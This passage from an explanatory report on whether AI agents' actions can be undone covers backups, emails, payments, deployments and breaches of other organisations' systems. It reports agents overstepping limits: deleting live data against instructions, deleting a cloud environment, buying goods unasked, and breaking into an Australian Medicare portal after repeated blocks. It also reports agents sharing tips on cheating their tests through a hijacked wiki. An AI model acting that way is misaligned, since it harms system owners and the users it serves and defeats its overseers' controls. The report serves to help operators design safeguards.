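Live data and backups can also be lost together when they depend on one account. In 2024, Google's cloud service deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, and copies in other regions of the same service did not prevent the loss. A backup with another company saved the data, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). No AI agent was involved. In May 2026, Google blocked Railway's own account, which took Railway offline. So a company that keeps its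 live data and all its backups with one host should also check which companies that host depends on.

#### Wrong beliefs about what can come back

Lemkin's agent was wrong about rollback, and Railway's staff gave customers conflicting information. Around March 2026, an employee wrote in the thread *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* that Railway kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. After deleting the wrong volume through the API on April 13, another customer asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether Railway had any copy. An employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

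Less than two weeks later, Railway restored PocketOS's data from backups that it says it keeps whether or not a customer sets any up. The employees may not have known about these backups, or Railway may have reserved them for its own failures and made an exception for PocketOS. If a copy of the April 13 volume existed, its owner may have given up on data that Railway could have restored.

False confidence in backups is dangerous too. Crane believed he had recent backups, and docrocket-mad had read Railway's statement and expected the disaster backups to cover a dropped database. The shop could test such beliefs beforehand by deleting a practice database in several ways and trying to recover it each time. This takes an afternoon and checks the people and permissions involved as well as the backup copy.

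### Component failures and normal accidents

The Replit deletion was a component failure accident in Perrow's terms. The agent disregarded an instruction, no other safeguard protected the live data, and the loss was the expected result of a deletion command. The reset of the personal website was also a component failure accident, although outdated instructions made the loss somewhat worse. There is too little evidence to classify the cases of the deleted files and the television edit.

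The PocketOS case comes closer to a normal accident. Five faults combined to destroy live data and its backups that afternoon: a mismatched credential in staging, a token in the wrong file, the token's excessive access, a request type without a delay, and backups on the same volume. None of them would have done so alone, and Crane had not foreseen the combination. Precedents do not rule out a normal accident, since Three Mile Island had them too.

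But Perrow excluded accidents that followed from large and avoidable mistakes. Railway's documentation warned that deletion through the API was permanent and that wiping a volume destroyed its backups, and the customer who lost a database on April 13 had used the same type of request. The interaction was also easy to understand afterwards, because everything followed in an expected sequence once the agent had sent the request with that token. The deletion is better described as a component failure accident with several missing barriers. The confusion over the surviving backups fits Perrow's theory more closely, because the people attempting the recovery could not see the system's true state.

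Coupling also changed during the incident. For nine seconds it was extremely tight, and nobody had a chance to step in. It was looser afterwards, because the off-site copy stayed unchanged while Crane looked for help, and he found substitutes for some of the missing records. Recovery of the data could wait until Sunday, which would not have been possible for a reactor crew. But the rental companies could not wait that long, because they had customers at the counter on Saturday morning.

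### Which incidents people publish

We cannot tell from these cases how often agents delete data or how often undo works. If an agent deletes a folder and its user restores it a minute later, hardly anyone writes about it. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistaken deletions, users quickly reverse 990 of them, and the owners of the other ten all complain in public. The published cases would then include only failures, even though undo worked 99 percent of the time. But some companies probably keep serious losses quiet to protect their reputation, so there may be more failures than those published.

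Publicity also depends on who is involved. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, and it included an apparent confession by an AI. The customer who made nearly the same deletion 11 days earlier described it as their own mistake and got a single reply from an employee. A count of press reports would include the agent's deletion but not the customer's, and so might overstate the share of such losses that agents cause.

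Incident databases that rely on news reports have the same problems. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The entry is dated April 27, a day after Crane announced the recovery. Early reports can also get the cause wrong. Örn's October 14 headline stated as fact that an agent had deleted the Swedish show, while the headline of Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) is phrased as a question.

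Hosting companies could provide much better figures. Railway's delayed deletion already records when somebody schedules or cancels a deletion. If the company also recorded whether a person or an agent sent each request, it could report how many deletions customers reverse, how long they take to notice, and how many customers ask for help only after the 48 hours have passed.

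## Messages, payments, deployments and actions in outside systems

Railway could restore PocketOS's database because it ran the servers and held the backups. Once an agent's action reaches a customer's inbox, a bank or another organization's server, the agent's operator has to ask someone else to undo it, and they may refuse or be unable to help.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, designed TaskVM, an agent interface for working with other companies' applications, which it cannot return to an earlier state. In their example, a user postpones a project briefing by a day. The agent has to change the calendar entry and the announcement to the team, but must not change a flight that the user has already paid for. TaskVM labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and before a rollback it shows the user which effects it cannot undo. It "rolls back"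 a mistaken notice by sending a cancellation.

### Messages

An email leaves the online shop's control when the shop's mail server hands it to the recipient's. Gmail waits five to 30 seconds before sending a message, and its "Undo Send" button cancels the message during that delay. Outlook can recall a delivered message, but only within one organization, which controls both mailboxes. Even then, the recipient may already have read it.

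How much a correction can repair depends on what the message contained. If the shop's agent emails 500 customers the wrong closing date for a sale, a second email repairs most of the damage, although some customers will read only the first. If the agent sends out a password, the shop can change it so that the leaked one no longer works. But if the agent sends Silva's receipt to another person named Silva, that person now knows what a stranger bought and perhaps where they live. An apology does not remove that knowledge, and the shop cannot confirm that the recipient has deleted every copy.

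A leak therefore cannot be undone, even when the shop has lost no data. One surviving copy is enough to restore a deleted file, but reversing a leak would require finding and destroying every leaked copy. The law deals with leaks mainly through compensation. In the European Union, a company that discovers a leak of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

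Agents have also published material on sites their operator did not own. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them. Wikis normally keep earlier versions of their pages, so the site's owners could probably remove the posts. Removing them would not affect agents that had already read the tips, and OpenAI would still have to work out which test results were affected. OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning that its agents had not followed human intentions, but did not say when it had learned of the incident.

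A 30-second delay helps a person who spots a mistake just after pressing "send". An agent needs a separate check during the delay, since it may just move on to its next step. A longer delay also gives people time to check, but some messages lose their value quickly. A customer waiting for a password-reset link will probably give up before a 15-minute hold ends.

### Payments

Card payments can have a built-in delay. When a shop authorizes a charge, the customer's bank confirms that the card can cover the amount and reserves it. The shop collects the money later, in a step called capture. This solves a problem with holding charges in an outbox, which left the agent to finish its task without knowing whether the bank would decline the card. If the shop authorizes the $1,200 charge at once and captures it that evening, the agent gets the bank's answer immediately and the programmers have the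 afternoon to notice that the agent chose the wrong Silva. They can then cancel the authorization, although the wrong customer has $1,200 less available credit until the bank releases the hold.

After a payment is captured, the shop can only send a refund, which may take days to arrive, and the payment processor may keep its fee.

If the shop never notices, the customer can dispute the charge. US law gives credit card holders 60 days from the first statement showing a billing error to report it, and the card networks' rules commonly allow about 120 days for a dispute. If the dispute succeeds, the shop loses the money and usually pays a fee. The long reversal window protects the customer but leaves the shop unsure for up to four months whether it can keep the money, even if it has already shipped the goods.

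Disputes are less useful when the agent is the buyer. They mainly cover fraud, billing errors, and goods that never came or were not as described. Suppose the shop's agent orders 500 boxes instead of 50. If the supplier delivers all 500, the shop has little basis for a dispute, because it authorized the agent to buy and the supplier filled the order correctly.

A small purchase in 2025 had the same structure. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him first. OpenAI said Operator should have asked for confirmation. The store had supplied what the agent ordered, so the problem was between Fowler and OpenAI, and a card dispute with the store would have been a poor remedy.

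#### Instant transfers and cryptocurrency

Instant bank transfers leave much less time to cancel. Under the Federal Reserve's rules for FedNow, its instant payment service, a transfer is final once it has settled, which takes seconds. The sender's bank can request the money back, but the receiving bank does not have to return it. In the European Union, an instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds, and the sender generally needs the recipient's consent to get it back.

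Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before the payer confirms a transfer. This check catches many mistyped numbers, but it would not catch a refund to the wrong customer named Silva, because that customer's name and account number match.

Fast transfers in Britain are final, but since October 2024 payment companies have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The transfer stands and the companies bear the loss. The rule covers deception, so it would not help someone whose own agent picked the wrong payee.

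Bitcoin is designed to make payments harder to reverse. In the 2008 paper that introduced it, Satoshi Nakamoto argued that payments that are "computationally impractical to reverse" would protect sellers from fraud. The network adds a block of transactions roughly every ten minutes, and each new block makes the earlier ones harder to change. Before a payment enters a block, the sender can sometimes replace it by offering a higher fee. After that, the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Issuers of some stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, can freeze tokens, but ordinary users cannot count on this after a mistake.

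| Payment | When the sender loses control | Who can return the money | Time for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | At capture, for the shop | The shop, or the card system through a dispute | Often about 120 days for a dispute |
| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds | The recipient, usually through their bank | No guaranteed window |
| Bitcoin | When the payment enters a block, or sooner | The recipient | Minutes at best |

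#### What agent-payment protocols provide

In 2025, several companies published rules for payments that agents make. These rules mostly limit what an agent can spend and record what its user agreed to. They rely on existing payment systems to return money after a mistake.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called mandates. An intent mandate describes what the agent may buy and when that permission expires, and can require that the goods be refundable. A cart mandate fixes the exact goods and price. If the agent orders 500 boxes and the user signed for 50, the records show where the error arose, which should help settle a dispute. Mandates might also have prevented the charge to the wrong Silva, who never signed anything for $1,200.

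OpenAI and the payment company Stripe took a related approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol. The agent receives a payment token that works for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. These restrictions limit the damage from a stolen or misused token, but the agent can still make a wrong purchase that costs less than the maximum. The seller handles returns and refunds.

x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets a program pay for a web service with stablecoins as part of its request. In its basic form the transfer is final, and a refund requires the seller to make a new payment. This is tolerable when an agent pays a fraction of a cent for a weather report. It would be a poor way to buy 500 boxes from a supplier that the shop had never dealt with.

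### Deployments

A deployment puts a new version of a program into use. If the new version has a fault, the company can usually reinstall the earlier one in minutes, but by then some customers may have given up, paid the wrong price or lost work.

In December 2025, an internal change disrupted Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve such a change, but it had the permissions of its operator, who had more access than expected.

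Amazon disputed the report. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said any developer tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the disruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon had earlier said only that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

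The two accounts of the December event are largely compatible, because a person can grant too much access and an agent can then use it badly. Amazon explained how the change became possible, but neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment. On either account, the event was a component failure accident in Perrow's sense, because the outage followed directly from the change.

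The case also shows why deletion can look safer to an agent than it is. Engineers often build environments from stored instructions so that they can recreate them at will. But if rebuilding takes 13 hours, customers have no service during that time, and restoring the environment does not undo the outage. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

#### Gradual release and feature switches

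A company can limit how many people a fault affects by releasing a new version in stages. For example, the shop could send 1 percent of its visitors to the new version, compare their rate of failed checkouts with everyone else's, and continue to 10, 50 and 100 percent only if the rate stays normal. If it rises, a program sends everyone back to the old version.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 checkouts a day and a fault breaks one in 50. A full release would cause about 200 failures on the first day. At the 1 percent stage, the fault would cause about two failures in a day, with an 87 percent chance of at least one.

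Rare faults are harder to catch this way. If the fault breaks one checkout in 1,000, the chance of seeing any failure among the day's 100 checkouts is 9.5 percent. The shop would need about 3,000 checkouts for a 95 percent chance, which would take 30 days at that stage. Larger stages would shorten the wait but expose more customers to the fault.

A feature switch separates installing code from using it. A shop can install a new checkout with the switch off, turn it on for some customers, and turn it off again within seconds without reinstalling anything. The old and new code must both keep working while the switch is in use. Switches also add complexity, since ten independent switches have 1,024 possible combinations, more than anyone is likely to test.

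In 2012, a reused switch and a badly chosen rollback contributed to a well-known deployment failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, though no AI agent was involved. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old trading function, which the eighth server still contained. When orders arrived, that server began sending a stream of unwanted trades to the market.

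Knight's staff then did an ordinary rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The orders still had the switch on, so those servers ran the old function too. The firm lost more than $460 million on trades made in about 45 minutes. The old code had been harmless only while orders did not use that switch, so before restoring an earlier version, a company has to check what the surrounding systems are sending to that version.

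#### New data and copied packages

Returning to old code can also fail when the old code cannot read data that the new code has written. Suppose the shop's agent deploys a version that stores street, city and postal code separately instead of in one line. The shop takes 300 orders before it finds a fault and restores the earlier version, which cannot read the addresses on those orders. Restoring the old database as well would lose the orders.

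Programmers avoid this by making the change in several releases. They first add the new fields and have the program fill in both these and the old one. Then they switch to reading the new fields, and delete the old one only when they are confident they will not go back. Every step before the deletion is reversible, but a change that could have taken an afternoon may take weeks.

Publishing code for others to use leaves even less control. On npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, an author can generally withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other npm package depends on it. After that, the conditions are stricter. Withdrawing a package does not delete the copies people have downloaded, so if an agent publishes a package containing a secret key, the key's owner has to replace it.

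Withdrawing a package can also cause damage. In 2016, a programmer removed left-pad, an 11-line package, from npm. Many larger projects depended on it, directly or through other packages, and could not be built until npm restored it a few hours later. A company that has published a faulty package is often better off releasing a corrected version and warning users about the old one than withdrawing it.

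### Systems that other people own

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent, an experimental model without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and, after repeated blocks, gained access to non-public parts of the portal. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

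The government learned of this almost three months later. The dates below are in Australian time. They come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails a minister released to parliament.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
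| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a mailbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia, which runs the portal, sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Its staff confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber security center | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
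| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The remaining two weeks passed after the report reached the government. Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox, where nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours.

OpenAI could do very little to repair the portal. Restoring the agent's environment to a checkpoint from before the breach would have left the files the agent had written on the government's server, and the server's credentials would still have been exposed. Only Services Australia could remove the files, change the credentials and close the security gap, and it could not start until it knew about the breach.

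A careless restore could have made matters worse by erasing the record of what the agent had done. Ding and colleagues argue that outside effects should remain traceable to the internal records that authorized them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of evaluation and training runs, a review it began after its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. Without such records, Services Australia might never have received a warning.

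The content of the warning also matters. OpenAI's email of September 10 said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Changing a password is one of the few effective remedies after a leak, and an owner who hears that no credentials are involved has less reason to do it.

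The direct harm seems to have been small. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only combined statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said that the system had not been compromised, which is hard to reconcile with the files the agent wrote to it. If the agent had reached a patient database, changing passwords afterwards would not have made the medical histories secret again.

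OpenAI's agents had reached three other Australian agencies. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI notified the Victorian health department on September 10, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on September 18, and a national health and welfare institute on September 24. At the institute, the agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. Because of one gap in OpenAI's controls, all four agencies had to investigate their own systems, though none had any part in OpenAI's training.

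OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also late with two further incidents that it rated as critical, discovering or disclosing them only months afterward.

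Faster notice would give the owners of outside systems more time to respond. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Australia planned to make such notice compulsory. The government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review asks officials only to consider reporting deadlines. The review creates no duty and sets no start date.

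A sandbox can prevent this kind of breach if it blocks the agent's access to outside systems. Once a request has reached someone else's server, the sandbox protects only the operator's own systems. The same limit applies if the shop's agent cancels an order in a supplier's system or edits a shared document at a customer's company. The other organization may have good backups, but it decides whether to restore them, and doing so may erase work other people have done since the backup.

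### Delay, spending limits, approval and small batches

An operator who cannot reverse an effect can still delay it, reduce it or have somebody check it first. These measures all add slack and take time.

Delaying an action works best when the recipient does not need it immediately. The shop can capture card payments in the evening and send receipts afterward without annoying many customers, but it cannot hold a bid in an auction that closes in two minutes. Delay also helps little with an agent's web searches, since the agent needs each result before it can choose the next step. For searches, the shop would do better to restrict which sites the agent can contact.

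A spending limit caps the damage even if nobody is watching. If the shop's agent may charge each customer at most $2,000 a day, it can still charge the wrong Silva $1,200, but it cannot repeat the charge that day. If nobody notices for three days, the most that customer can lose is $6,000. A genuine order for $2,500 would have to wait for a person to raise the limit. The shop can similarly cap how many customer records an agent may read in an hour, although reading even one record can do harm.

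Approval can catch errors that a limit misses if the reviewer sees the right information. "Charge Silva $1,200?" looks fine for either customer, but adding the order number and the goods can help the reviewer notice that the customer is wrong. The approval requirement also has to cover the permissions the agent actually has, since Kiro's usual two approvals reportedly did not prevent the December change. At two minutes per check, reviewing 40 charges a day takes 80 minutes.

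TaskVM gives an idea of how much machine time closer supervision adds. On 36 test tasks, it took about nine minutes per task, 2.2 times as long as an agent that used the applications directly, which took about four. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks and the direct agent in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In trials that tested restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in four of six and the direct agent in none of three. Those restores covered only effects that the test applications allowed TaskVM to reverse.

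In a separate experiment with 37 people, Yang and colleagues showed participants the same recorded results through TaskVM and through an ordinary chat interface. Participants trusted the agent more and felt more able to recover from errors with TaskVM. That confidence is justified for a draft the user can still edit, but users could lose money if they feel the same confidence about settled payments, which is a good reason to mark those payments clearly as irreversible.

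Small batches limit how far a mistake can spread before somebody notices. Suppose the agent has to email 1,000 customers about a price change and has the price wrong. If it sends everything at once, all 1,000 messages go out before anyone can react. If it sends 50 every 15 minutes and a customer's reply alerts the shop after 20 minutes, only 100 have gone out. Batching also delays a correct mailing, which takes four hours and 45 minutes instead of a few seconds. That delay hardly matters for a price that changes next week, but it would be far too long for a warning about a dangerous product.
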